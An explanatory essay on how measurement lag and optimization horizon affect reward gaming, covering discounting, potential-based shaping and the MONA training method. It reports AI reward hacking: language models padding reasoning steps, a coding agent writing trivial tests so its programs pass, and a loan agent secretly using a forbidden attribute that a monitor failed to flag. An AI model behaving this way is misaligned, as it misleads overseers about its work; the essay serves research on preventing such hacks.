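# How the delay between an action and its measurement affects the gaming of rewards

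## Measurement lag, evaluation window and optimization horizon

Firms and software engineers both steer behaviour by rewarding measured results. A company pays its managers a bonus based on profit. In reinforcement learning, an engineer lets a computer program try actions, gives it numerical rewards, and adjusts it so that it takes higher-reward actions more often. The measurement is a proxy for something harder to observe, and the person or program can sometimes raise it without delivering what it is meant to track. How easily they can do so depends partly on how long after an action the measurement takes place and how far ahead they have reason to plan.

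A factory manager earns a bonus based on annual profit. In year one she cancels most routine maintenance, which cuts spending and raises the profit shown in that year's accounts. The machines run without trouble for two more years, then fail in year four.

The case is realistic. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed and interviewed more than 400 executives for *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, and 78% admitted to sacrificing long-term value to smooth earnings. According to a press report on the survey, *Survey Finds Profit Pressure Is Leading to Poor Decisions*, about 80% would make cuts to research, advertising or maintenance spending that were harmless in the short run but could do harm over time.

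### Four dates

Discussions of "long-term incentives" tend not to distinguish between when a manager acts, when her action has its effects, when performance is measured and when she is paid. In the manager's case, she acts in year one, and her action saves money that year but causes a breakdown in year four. The accountants measure profit at the end of year one, and the board pays her bonus some weeks later, early in year two.

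The measurement lag is the time between an action and the measurement of its result. The manager's results are measured in the yearly accounts, so her lag is at most twelve months, ranging from a few weeks for a cut in December to almost a year for a cut in January. The evaluation window is the period after an action in which its consequences count towards the reward. The manager's window closes on the last day of year one, so it includes the saving but not the breakdown.

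Lag and window often grow together, because nobody can measure a consequence before it happens. But the lag can also grow while the window stays the same. If the auditors take until year five to settle the profit of year one, the lag is about four years, but the window still covers only year one, so the breakdown still does not count.

The payment date is a separate matter. If the board holds the bonus back until year five but calculates it from the profit of year one, the manager waits longer for the same sum, and the breakdown does not reduce it. Delaying payment affects this kind of gaming only when the amount depends on something that happens in the meantime. For example, an executive who receives shares today does not own them outright, and usually cannot sell them, until a later vesting date, and the share price may have changed by then. In forecasting, the date that matters is the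 resolution date, when the organisers settle a question against the facts and can score the forecasts.

### Proxies and reward hacking

Profit in year one is a proxy, which the board measures and rewards in place of its real goal, a factory that keeps earning money. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write r* for the true objective and r̃ for the proxy, and call the difference r* − r̃ the proxy gap. They connect this gap with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target.

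Reward hacking, or "gaming" in everyday language, means scoring highly on the measured reward through behaviour that the designer does not want. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on using short horizons to train programs, adds the condition that the designer would not want the behaviour if they understood it. A manager can therefore have gamed her bonus even if the board, which sees only the accounts, is delighted with her. The definition does not require bad intent, since a program can learn such behaviour simply because training reinforced whatever scored well.

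Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They define it as optimizing an imperfect proxy in a way that leads to poor performance on the true reward. They call a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return. They prove that if the agent can use any rule for choosing actions, including randomized rules, only trivial cases meet this condition, such as a reward that never varies. Profit over ten years is also a proxy, so a better choice of window seems unlikely to rule out gaming, though it might make gaming harder.

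Part of the proxy gap arises only because some outcomes take time to appear. In *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, Braganza (2022) points out that people who must rank competitors now cannot wait for long-term outcomes, so information about those outcomes never enters the measure. Journal editors, for example, must decide whether to accept a study before they can know whether it will replicate. By the same reasoning, we would expect quarterly earnings reports to draw a company's attention to results that fall within the quarter.

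Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, notes that instead of waiting for final outcomes, evaluators measure intermediate ones, whose relation to the final goal is often unknown or poorly understood. He adds that slow feedback leaves participants unsure what they are supposed to do, and that a delayed reward such as an end-of-year bonus may motivate less than an immediate one. Lengthening the window therefore has drawbacks for a board, even if it makes gaming harder.

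### The optimization horizon and the discount factor

The optimization horizon is how many future steps of reward an agent's training or contract makes it take into account when it acts. An agent can be a person or a program, and a step is whatever unit suits the case, such as a year for the manager or a move for a chess program.

The simplest horizon is finite. One adds up the rewards over a fixed number of steps and stops. If a task has no natural end, the total may grow without limit, and the sum then no longer separates good conduct from bad. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, in *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011), describe the most common remedy, which is a discount factor. This is a number between 0 and 1, written γ, by which a reward loses weight with each step of delay. If r_t is the reward that arrives t steps from now, the discounted return is

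G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … = Σ γ^t · r_t

and training aims to make G as large as possible on average. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls an agent short-sighted when γ is close to zero; close to one, future rewards weigh more heavily. At γ = 0 only r₀ is left. This is myopic optimization, in which training reinforces each action only by its immediate reward.

A rule of thumb converts γ into a horizon of 1/(1−γ) steps. If the reward is 1 at every step, the return is 1 + γ + γ² + …, which adds up to 1/(1−γ). With γ = 0.9 the total is 10, the same as if the first ten rewards counted in full and the rest not at all. With γ = 0.99 it is 100. *POMRL* (2022), a paper on planning with imperfect models, uses 1/(1−γ) as the effective planning horizon.

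Other definitions of the horizon give different numbers. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, calls 1/(1−γ) a "quasi-horizon" and reserves "effective horizon" for the point by which half of the total weight has gone, which is about 7 steps for γ = 0.9 and about 69 for γ = 0.99. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses the number of steps that cover all but a small fraction ε of the weight. For ε = 5%, this is 29 steps for γ = 0.9 and 299 for γ = 0.99. The ten steps that 1/(1−γ) gives for γ = 0.9 are a scale rather than a boundary, since about 35% of the weight lies beyond them.

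γ can also be read as the probability that a process continues to the next step. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks note that discounting suits a process that may end at any step with probability 1−γ, such as the work of a robot that can break down. If the manager has a one in ten chance of leaving the firm each year, her γ is 0.9 and she can expect to stay about ten years, including the current one.

Changing the discount factor γ alone can change which action is best. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a fork with one branch that gives rewards of 0, then 50, then −50. That branch's return, 50γ − 50γ², is zero at γ = 0, rises to 12.5 at γ = 0.5, and falls back to zero at γ = 1. The best policy takes this branch for intermediate values of γ and the other branch for very small and very large ones.

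### Hard cut-offs and smooth discounting

A horizon of "ten steps" can mean a hard cut-off after ten steps or a discount factor of 0.9. The two weight rewards over time quite differently.

| Steps until the reward arrives | Weight with a cut-off after 10 steps | Weight with γ = 0.9 | Weight with γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
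| 30 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.00003 | 0.37 |

Suppose a manager cuts maintenance and the machines fail three years later. With a yearly discount factor of γ = 0.9, the manager gives the failure 73% of its full weight; with a cut-off after one year, the manager gives it none. As long as γ is above 0, a large enough cost can change a discounted decision however distant it is, but a cost past a hard cut-off has no effect at any size. Farquhar and colleagues make the same contrast for training, noting that a cut-off values nearby rewards highly and guarantees that rewards past a certain step have no influence, whereas under discounting the influence falls gradually.

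Designers can also combine a discount factor, γ, with a fixed horizon. *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning* (De Asis, Chan and colleagues, 2019) defines a fixed-horizon return that discounts the next h rewards and ignores the rest. Since the sum has finitely many terms, γ can equal 1 even in a task that never ends. As h grows, the fixed-horizon return approaches the ordinary discounted return.

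It also matters whether the cut-off is fixed or moves. An annual bonus has a fixed closing date, so the window shrinks as that date approaches. A rule such as "always count this period and the next" moves the cut-off forward each period, and Hutter gives an example of how this can fail. An agent may claim a single prize at any time, and the prize is worth (k−1)/k if claimed in period k, so it grows slightly with waiting. Under the two-period rule, claiming next period always looks better than claiming now, so the agent puts off the claim forever and earns nothing. With a constant discount factor, the plan that is best today is still best tomorrow, so the agent does not reverse its plan in this way.

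An agent's planning horizon can differ from the period over which the designer judges the result. *POMRL* uses two discount factors, one for evaluating a plan and a lower one for making it, because planning far ahead with a poor model can do more harm than good. A similar mismatch arises in the factory if the board sets a bonus on each of the next five years' profits and the manager expects to leave after two. The bonuses for the last three years then carry little weight in her decision.

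### Why a long lag is not a long horizon

Measurement lag and optimization horizon are easy to confuse because lengthening either makes a scheme seem focused on the long term. Suppose the board hires engineers to judge one decision, the maintenance cut, and pays the manager for it according to their verdict, which takes three years. The lag is three years, but the optimization horizon is a single step. Rewards from her later decisions don't count toward the reward for this one, so the payment gives her no reason to treat the cut as groundwork for a later gain.

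Farquhar and colleagues build their training method on this separation. They optimize each action only for its own score, but they allow the judging behind that score to be slow and laborious, such as a prediction market, a tournament or an entire research project. The judges should avoid using the actual outcome of the agent's action. Their verdict is then foresight feedback, which is given before the outcome is known, rather than hindsight feedback, which is given after.

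If the engineers study the machines and predict trouble, they assess the cut by itself. If they wait until year four and count breakdowns, the evaluation window stretches to four years, and the score for the cut also depends on everything the manager did to the machines in between. At the extreme, as Farquhar and colleagues observe, an overseer could wait for all the events to play out, observe the final reward and base the score on the calculation used in ordinary reinforcement learning. The optimization horizon would still nominally be one step, but the incentives would be those of ordinary reinforcement learning.

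A short lag can also occur with a long horizon. A chess program that plays against itself can finish a game in seconds, and the result then counts for every move back to the opening. Lag is measured in clock time and the horizon in steps of reward. *Posterior Sampling with Delayed Feedback for Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2023) uses separate symbols for the two: H is the number of steps in an episode (one complete run of a task), and τ is the delay between the end of the episode and when the learner can observe what happened in it. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that in recommender systems, which choose items to show a user, it may take weeks to determine the true reward for a recommended item. The lag is then long even if the designer optimizes each recommendation on its own, which makes the horizon short.

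A later consequence can influence a present choice in two ways. It can affect the score for the present action, if the evaluation window is long enough to include it or the judge foresees it. It can also affect a later reward, which the agent takes into account only if its optimization horizon extends that far. A designer can lengthen the window without lengthening the horizon, or the reverse.

Whether a longer evaluation window makes gaming harder may depend on the kind of gaming. A deferred-cost exploit raises the measure now and does its damage later, so a longer window can include the damage. In the case of the maintenance cut, a four-year window would have included the breakdown. But a longer window often comes with a longer optimization horizon, and an agent that gains from preparation can prepare for undeserved rewards as well as deserved ones. A longer window could therefore encourage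 multi-step reward hacks, in which the early steps earn no reward themselves but make a later, undeserved reward possible.

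## When a longer window deters exploitation and when it enables it

A small model with two exploits can show why a longer window sometimes deters exploitation and sometimes enables it. The numbers are made up for illustration. The agent acts in period 0. An evaluation window of length h includes every reward from period 0 through period h, and the agent plans exactly that far ahead, so h is also the optimization horizon.

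### A model with two exploits

In the deferred-cost exploit, the factory manager cuts maintenance, which adds 3 to measured profit in period 0 and subtracts 5 in period 4, when the machines fail. She gains 3 if h is 3 or less, because the breakdown never counts against her. If h is 4 or more, she loses 2 overall and has no reason to make the cut.

The multi-step reward hack requires the manager to spend 2.5 in period 0 on an accounting system that lets her charge some of her costs to another factory from period 3 onwards. This adds 1 to her measured profit each period, although the company gains nothing. The added profit totals 2 by period 4, which does not cover the set-up cost, and 3 by period 5, so the hack pays only if h is at least 5.

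| Window length h | Maintenance cut, failure in period 4 | Maintenance cut, failure in period 6 | Accounting hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +3 | +3 | −2.5 |
| 3 | +3 | +3 | −1.5 |
| 4 | −2 | +3 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −2 | +3 | +0.5 |
| 6 | −2 | −2 | +1.5 |
| 10 | −2 | −2 | +5.5 |

If the machines fail in period 4, a horizon of exactly 4 periods rules out both exploits. If they fail in period 6, no single horizon does, because the board needs at least 6 periods to include the breakdown and at most 4 to keep the hack unprofitable. With a horizon of 5, both exploits are profitable.

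More generally, a single horizon works only if the slowest damage arrives before the quickest exploit yields a net gain. The horizon must fall between those two times, and the board would have to know both. In this example the range is only one period wide, and each further exploit the manager can think of may narrow it. Farquhar and colleagues found a middle range in a simulated grid world when the agent's guidance was noisy.

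A short horizon blocks the accounting hack only because the set-up costs something. If the supplier of the accounting system paid the factory a rebate of 3, the set-up would earn 0.5 at once and the manager would install it under any horizon. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that, even under their method, an agent can stumble into a long hack if the preparation happens to score well in the short run, though they consider this much less dangerous than an agent that searches for such hacks. They also give a case where an agent that looks one step ahead earns a total of 91 and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. A longer horizon therefore does not always raise even the measured reward, and they treat the link between longer horizons and more hacking as a rule of thumb.

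### Discounting instead of a cut-off

Including the breakdown in the window is not enough if the manager discounts the future. With a discount factor γ, the maintenance cut is worth

3 − 5γ⁴

which is positive whenever γ is below (3/5)^(1/4), or about 0.88. At γ = 0.8, for example, a loss of 5 four periods away weighs only about 2, so she makes the cut even though the board will measure the damage and charge her for it. The horizon of 4 that ruled out both exploits therefore does so only for a fairly patient manager.

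The board could also drop the cut-off and rely on γ alone. If the accounting hack brings in 1 per period forever, its income is worth γ³/(1−γ) today, which exceeds the set-up cost of 2.5 once γ is above about 0.80. The maintenance cut is profitable when γ is below 0.88, so at least one of the two is profitable at every value of γ, and both are between 0.80 and 0.88.

This result depends on how long the hack lasts. If auditors discover it after three payments, it is worthwhile only when γ is above about 0.955, and any γ between 0.89 and 0.95 rules out both exploits. A γ of 0.94 rules them out even if the machines fail in period 6, the case that no cut-off could handle. Neither discounting nor a cut-off is a better way to limit the horizon in general.

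### Noise and the strength of incentives

Delaying measurement has a drawback even when nobody is gaming the reward, because prices change, customers leave and other people make decisions in the meantime, and all of this affects the result. A 1987 model of pay by the economists Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom shows how such noise weakens the best available incentive. Holmstrom's *Lecture Slides* (2016) derive this effect in a few steps.

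A worker chooses an effort e, but the employer observes only the output x = e + ε, where ε is random noise with mean zero and variance σ². The employer pays αx + β, so the strength of the incentive, α, is the share of each extra unit of output that goes to the worker. Effort costs the worker ce²/2, where the curvature c determines how quickly each further unit of effort becomes harder. A worker with risk aversion r values uncertain pay at its average minus rα²σ²/2.

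The worker raises her effort until the next unit costs as much as it pays, which gives e = α/c. An α of 1 would produce the efficient effort, but it would also put all of the noise into her pay, and the employer would have to compensate her for that. The α that maximizes the joint gain of worker and employer is

α* = 1/(1 + rcσ²)

When r = c = 1, the best α is 0.5 if σ² is 1 and 0.2 if σ² is 4. The joint gain falls from 0.25 to 0.10, compared with 0.50 without noise. An employer who kept α at 0.5 when σ² is 4 would produce a joint loss of 0.125, which is worse than paying a fixed wage and getting no effort.

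If unrelated events add a variance of 1 in each period, σ² rises from 1 to 4 when the judge waits four periods instead of one. After ten periods the best α is about 0.09. But the formula assumes that the employer learns nothing new about the worker's effort from the late measurement. In the maintenance case the employer does learn something new, because the breakdown doesn't appear in the accounts for period 0. Noise is therefore mainly a reason not to wait longer than the damage takes to appear.

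The formula applies to pay that rises in a straight line with results. Holmstrom warns against targets, which create a jump in pay at one level of output. A salesperson with a monthly quota works hard late in the month if she is close to it, and slacks off once she has reached it or has no hope of reaching it. If she can also alter the figures at the last minute, even slightly, she will do so when she is close to the quota.

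A noisy late measurement also affects how much the employer should pay for what it can measure early. Holmstrom's example is a worwho produces quantity, which the employer observes exactly, and quality, which it observes with noise. Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* uses the same linear model, mostly in a version where higher pay for one task always draws some attention away from the others. Suppose that a unit of quantity or quality is worth 1 to the employer, that r and both curvatures are 1, and that each unit of effort on one task adds 0.2 to the marginal cost of the other. When the noise in quality rises from 1 to 4, the best rate for quality in Holmstrom's solution falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and the best rate for quantity also falls, from 0.9 to 0.84. If the employer paid 0.2 for quality but the full value of 1 for quantity, the worker would put no effort into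 quality. A board that adds a weak long-term bonus to a strong annual one could likewise get no effort toward long-term results.

Computer programs are not risk-averse in this sense, but they need more data to learn over long horizons. *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan, 2021) notes that the number of samples an algorithm needs grows with the square of the horizon or faster. AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II, trained on games of roughly 5,000 steps and needed more than 100 million samples.

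### Early bonuses and reward cycles

Late rewards are noisy and slow to learn from, so designers often add smaller rewards for progress along the way. This practice, called reward shaping in reinforcement learning, can create new ways to game the reward.

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the problem with a bicycle on a track of four positions. Each move costs 1, and reaching the goal at the far end earns 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every move towards the goal. A forward move now earns 2 and a backward move still costs 1, so each loop forward and back earns 1. Without discounting, the bicycle can always earn more by adding another loop before heading for the goal, so the best plan is to keep looping and never reach it.

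This has happened in an experiment. Klassen quotes a 1998 paper by Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, who rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but didn't punish it for driving away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

A similar loop has appeared in the written reasoning of language models. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on mathematics problems. The model received a reward for a correct final answer, and a second model, trained to tell correct steps from incorrect ones, scored each step of its working. The scores were added up, so more steps meant more reward, and the model began to pad its solutions with short, pointless steps, some of them a single word or an emoji. One such solution received a total reward of 146.42.

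Before this training, the model solved 24.90% of the problems in MATH, a standard test set. Training on correct answers alone raised this to 30.58%. With the step scores added, accuracy was 11.16% after the first round, and Gao and colleagues report that early figure because performance deteriorated badly in later rounds. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) describes the same pattern, in which rewards climbed quickly while the output became repetitive and accuracy fell.

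Some remedies penalize the loop directly. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a solution loses 0.3 if the scoring model flags its reasoning as circular and it doesn't reach the right answer. This relies on the scoring model recognizing the loop. Other remedies change how step scores are combined. *Stop Summation* (2025) attributes the problem to adding them up. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), replacing the sum of future rewards with their minimum substantially reduces the problem. This makes sense because padding cannot raise a minimum.

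A designer can also give each bonus only once. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone cannot accumulate, but can still change which route the agent prefers. If a detour reduces the reward by 2 but passes a milestone worth 3, the agent will take it.

### Potential-based shaping

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that one kind of bonus never changes which behaviour is best. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called the potential, to every state s, meaning every situation the agent can be in. A move from state s to state s′ then earns an extra

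F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains reward when it moves to a state with a higher potential and loses reward when it moves back. They proved that the optimal policies, or rules for choosing actions, are the same with this bonus as without it.

In Klassen's example, the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and γ is 1. A forward move earns the same bonus of 3 as before, but a backward move now loses an extra 3. Riding forward and back therefore earns no net bonus and loses 2 for the two moves, as it did before the designer added any bonus.

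The γ in the formula is necessary when the agent discounts future rewards. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent loops between a state with potential 0 and one with potential 3. The formula gives 2.7 for the move up and −3 for the move down, which is discounted to −2.7 because it comes one step later. The total is zero. If the designer left out γ and gave 3 for the move up and −3 for the move down, each loop would yield 3 − 2.7 = 0.3.

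The proof adds up the bonuses along a whole path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γ^T · Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Each potential in the middle is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last terms remain. As the number of steps T grows, γ^T shrinks towards zero, so the last term disappears provided that Φ is bounded. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) stresses that the agent can still earn a positive bonus on single moves in a loop, but cannot control the total. Similarly, a hiker who returns to her starting point has gained no height, whichever path she took. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) develops the parallel with conservative fields in physics, such as gravity.

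The theorem also has a converse, which is that no other bonus that depends only on the move is safe in every environment. Bahrpeyma notes that people sometimes read this too strongly, since other bonuses can be harmless in particular environments.

If a task ends after finitely many steps, the term γ^T · Φ(s_T) remains, and the agent may gain by finishing in a state with a high potential. The usual remedy is to set the potential of every end state to zero, which *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) also requires for potentials supplied by an AI model that compares images with text. In a pay contract, the window's closing date acts as an end state. If the board pays a manager for each year's change in the factory's appraised value, and she leaves after year two, she keeps the pay for whatever the last appraisal added.

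Gao and colleagues' most direct remedy for padding uses similar arithmetic. They rewarded the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps instead of the scores themselves, so the total no longer grew with the number of steps. Accuracy recovered to 30.68%. Adding a cap that kept every step's score at or below zero raised it to 31.44%, slightly better than training on correct answers alone.

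Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy for the measured reward, so it does not remove gaming that was already there. If the accounting hack is the manager's best plan under a ten-period window, it remains her best plan after shaping. Shaping also does not guarantee faster learning, and *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) warns that a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily by steering the agent's exploration in unproductive directions.

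### Replacing a late measurement with an early one

Shaping in the strict sense adds an early reward but keeps the late one, so the designer still has to wait for it. Avoiding that wait requires an early measurement that allows a shorter horizon. This is possible if the potential of each state equals its true value, meaning the total reward that the best policy would earn from there. The potential then contains everything about the future that matters for the decision, so the agent can find the best policy by acting myopically, as Cheng and colleagues write. Farquhar and colleagues prove the equivalent result for their own method.

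Suppose a perfectly informed engineer values the factory after every decision, and the board pays the manager for this period's profit plus the change in the engineer's valuation, with γ set to 1. The maintenance cut raises profit by 3 and lowers the valuation by 5, so it immediately reduces her pay by 2, whether the machines would fail in period 4 or period 6. The accounting system reduces her pay by 2.5 and leaves the valuation unchanged because it does nothing for the company. Both exploits are therefore unprofitable with a horizon of zero, even in the case that no single cut-off could handle.

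For this to work, the engineer has to estimate what the company wants rather than what the board measures. If he forecast the factory's measured profit instead, he would count the costs the manager is about to shift to the other factory as savings, and she would be rewarded for the hack on the day she installed the system.

He must also be accurate, since the theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell no longer protects the board from his mistakes. Errors in Φ cancel along the path when the horizon is unlimited, but they affect the decision directly when it is short. Cheng and colleagues make this trade-off adjustable. They shorten the horizon by multiplying the discount factor by a number λ between 0 and 1, then add (1−λ)γ times the estimated value of the next state to make up for what the agent no longer sees. At λ = 1 the agent ignores the estimate and solves the original problem, while at λ =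 0 it relies on the estimate for everything beyond the present step.

Cheng and colleagues demonstrate this on a chain of ten states where the best policy is always to move right. With λ = 0.5 and no estimate, the agent behaved short-sightedly. It found the best policy when given the values of an agent that moved at random, but not when given those of a short-sighted agent, even though the short-sighted agent earned more from the starting state. The random agent's values helped because they rose and fell along the chain as the true values did. An early measurement can therefore be wrong about the level of future reward and still be useful, as long as it ranks the options correctly. In their full method, they raise λ during training so that the agent relies less on the estimate as it gains its own experience.

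### When the agent can influence the estimate

The theorem assumes that Φ is a fixed function of the state, but in practice Φ is often somebody's opinion, which the agent may be able to change without changing the facts. For example, a share price may be used as a measure of a company's future profits while the company's executives decide what investors hear.

Suppose the manager spends 0.5 on a flattering report that raises the engineer's valuation by 4. The truth comes out in period 6 and the valuation falls back. If the manager is still on the same contract, she repays the 4 and has a net loss of 0.5. If her window closes before then, she keeps a net gain of 3.5. Inflating the estimate is thus itself a deferred-cost exploit, and the board again faces the problem that early measurement was supposed to solve.

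The cancellation also fails, however long the window, if each period doesn't open with the valuation that closed the previous one. Suppose a new engineer arrives every period, discards his predecessor's figure, and starts again from an honest one without charging the manager for the difference. The manager can then commission a flattering report every period and earn 3.5 each time, indefinitely, in a reward cycle like the bicycle's.

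Researchers differ on what the guarantee covers when the potential changes. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* cites a 2012 theorem by Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko as showing that the guarantee survives when Φ changes over time, so a designer can keep improving Φ during training. Bahrpeyma reads the theorem more narrowly, as covering, for instance, a potential that changes on a schedule. On this reading, if Φ depends on the learner itself, such as its current policy, the guarantee holds only for a larger problem whose states include those facts about the learner, and the best policy for the original task may change. The narrower reading seems right for an opinion that the agent can influence, because once the engineer's beliefs are part of the state, persuading him is one of the actions available to the manager.

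A designer who cannot prevent such influence can still limit how much reward it brings. In Gao and colleagues' training runs, a correct answer earned a reward of 5. When they rewarded the differences between step scores, those scores could add at most 1 to the total, however good the model became at pleasing its judge.

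## Reinforcement learning with a shortened optimization horizon

Farquhar and colleagues wanted a training method that would work even if nobody could recognize a hack by looking at it. In their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), all of the foresight comes from an overseer's opinion of how useful an action will be later. This replaces a late measurement with an early judgement, much as a board does when it pays its manager for this period's profit plus the change in an engineer's valuation.

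The researchers worry more about multi-step hacks than about single bad actions because early steps can undermine the evaluation of later ones. A long plan can also lead to situations that no human has seen before, where an overseer's judgement is least reliable.

### The training objective

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes expected discounted return, so each action gets credit for every later reward it helped cause. Training can therefore discover long plans, including ones that nobody designed or understands.

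The myopic objective for the action at step i keeps only its immediate reward, r_i. An agent trained on it can still behave in ways that pay off later, just as a language model trained to predict one word at a time can write a coherent paragraph. But training no longer searches for such behaviour, and in a task where the early steps earn nothing the agent may learn nothing useful. MONA therefore adds an approval reward A_i, which is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improved the agent's prospects:

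r_i + A_i

In a post about the paper, Farquhar and colleagues write that foresight can come from the reward, when the person who sets it considers future consequences, or from the optimization, when the algorithm learns by trial and error which actions eventually lead to high reward. MONA uses only the first source, so training encourages only plans that an overseer expects to be good. The agent can still go beyond what a human would have done, for example by proposing something new and explaining why it would work.

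Between MONA and ordinary training there is a range of objectives that count M rewards and then stop:

r_i + γ·r_(i+1) + … + γ^(M−1)·r_(i+M−1) + approval of the situation reached after M steps

Optimizing over M steps is MONA when M = 1 and ordinary reinforcement learning when M equals the length of the task. For values in between, rewards beyond the horizon still have an indirect effect, because they shape the agent's later actions, some of which fall within the current M steps. Farquhar and colleagues consider this effect hard to predict, but probably more benign than optimizing for the distant rewards directly.

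MONA requires a small change to the training code. The usual algorithm collects complete runs of the task and passes rewards back from the end to the beginning. For MONA, the researchers cut each run into one-step episodes, add the approval to each reward, and apply the same algorithm to these episodes.

The overseer does not have to be perfect. Suppose the approval equals the reward that some expert would go on to earn from the next state. In every state, the agent then picks the action that would be best if the expert took over afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent earns at least as much as the expert from every state, since the expert's own choice is always one of the options. This guarantee covers only the measured reward, which the expert may not have deserved.

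### Which future states the agent has an incentive to control

The main theoretical result uses a causal influence diagram, a graph in which arrows run from each variable to the variables it affects, with the agent's decision and the rewards it is trained on marked separately. Tom Everitt and colleagues had earlier shown that an agent has an incentive to control a variable exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision, through that variable, to a reward that counts for the decision.

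In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action affects the next state and, through it, every later state, each of which leads to a reward that counts. The agent therefore has an incentive to control all later states and rewards. Under MONA, the only rewards that count for an action are its immediate reward and its approval. The agent has an incentive to control these and the state that the action immediately produces, but nothing after that.

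In the factory, the manager would have no reason to install the accounting system in period 0, because the transfers begin in period 3 and count only towards her pay for later decisions. The method therefore removes the incentive to prepare an exploit. It doesn't remove the incentive to use an existing one, so if a predecessor had already installed the system, the manager would still have a reason to use it in period 3.

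The agent still has an incentive to control the approval, so it can gain by making an action look better than it is. But it has no incentive to use a step now to make the overseer easier to fool later. The theorem covers only the incentives that this training creates. An agent that acquired other goals elsewhere could still pursue a multi-step hack, and a designer who chose among trained agents by their long-run results would restore some of the incentive for such hacks.

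### Two tasks for language models

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three environments. In each, both methods received the same rewards, so they differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions.

For each Python problem in the coding task, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model first wrote ten tests, each consisting of an input and the output that a correct program should give. It then wrote the program. A fixed copy of the model graded each test, giving 1 point if the input was valid and the expected output correct, 0.3 if only one of these was true, and 0 otherwise. The agent earned nothing for testing a wide range of cases. The program's score was the share of the agent's own tests that it passed, minus a penalty for length. The researchers measured the agent's true performance with ten to twenty tests of their own for each problem. They had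 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation.

The reward for the tests had a tenth the weight of the reward for the program. Suppose the agent can write either thorough tests, and its program will pass 70% of them, or easy tests, and its program will pass them all. Both sets are correct and earn the full test reward. Ignoring the length penalty, ordinary training credits the first step with 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8 for the thorough tests and 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 for the easy ones, so it reinforces writing easy tests. MONA credits the first step with 0.1 in both cases.

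The researchers ran each method ten times with different random seeds. Ordinary training achieved higher measured reward than MONA, but its programs did badly on the held-out tests, where MONA did better.

The transcripts show how the hack developed. After 300 to 400 training steps, both agents had begun to write better programs, but the ordinary agent's tests were already narrower. For a problem about capitalizing the first and last letter of each word in a text, it tested only single words and an empty text, while the MONA agent also tested whole sentences. After about 500 steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged, whereas the MONA agent's program sorted the list. Later the ordinary agent settled on programs that returned a constant.

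The length penalty probably made this hack more attractive. It took 0.002 off the reward for each character, or between 0.2 and 1 for a typical answer, when passing every test earned only 1. An agent that made its tests easier could therefore pass more of them and also lose less to the penalty by writing a shorter program. The starting point was also artificial, because Gemini was already good at such problems and the researchers instructed it to be a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They believe this subtly affected what the model tried during training.

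Both agents tried multi-step hacks during training, so lack of exposure alone does not explain why the MONA agent avoided them. Its reward gave no credit for breadth, so its wider tests presumably reflect the model's existing test-writing habits, which ordinary training weakened and MONA did not change.

The second task, deciding on loan applications, also had two steps. The model first summarized an application, then decided on it from the summary alone. The designers forbade it to consider one attribute of the applicant, but built the data so that using the attribute would increase its reward. After ordinary training, the decisions depended on the attribute, even though an automatic monitor flagged almost nothing in the summaries. The researchers confirmed this by changing only that attribute, which greatly reduced the agent's reward. The same change did not affect the MONA agent, which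 scored about as well as is possible without using the attribute. These results held across five seeds.

To test whether the loan hack really needed two steps, the researchers gave the agent's summaries to an untrained copy of the model and let the copy decide. Early in ordinary training, the copy did almost as well as the agent, so the agent was then exploiting a reader's existing habits. Later the agent outperformed the copy, which means it had learned to write and read its summaries in a coordinated way.

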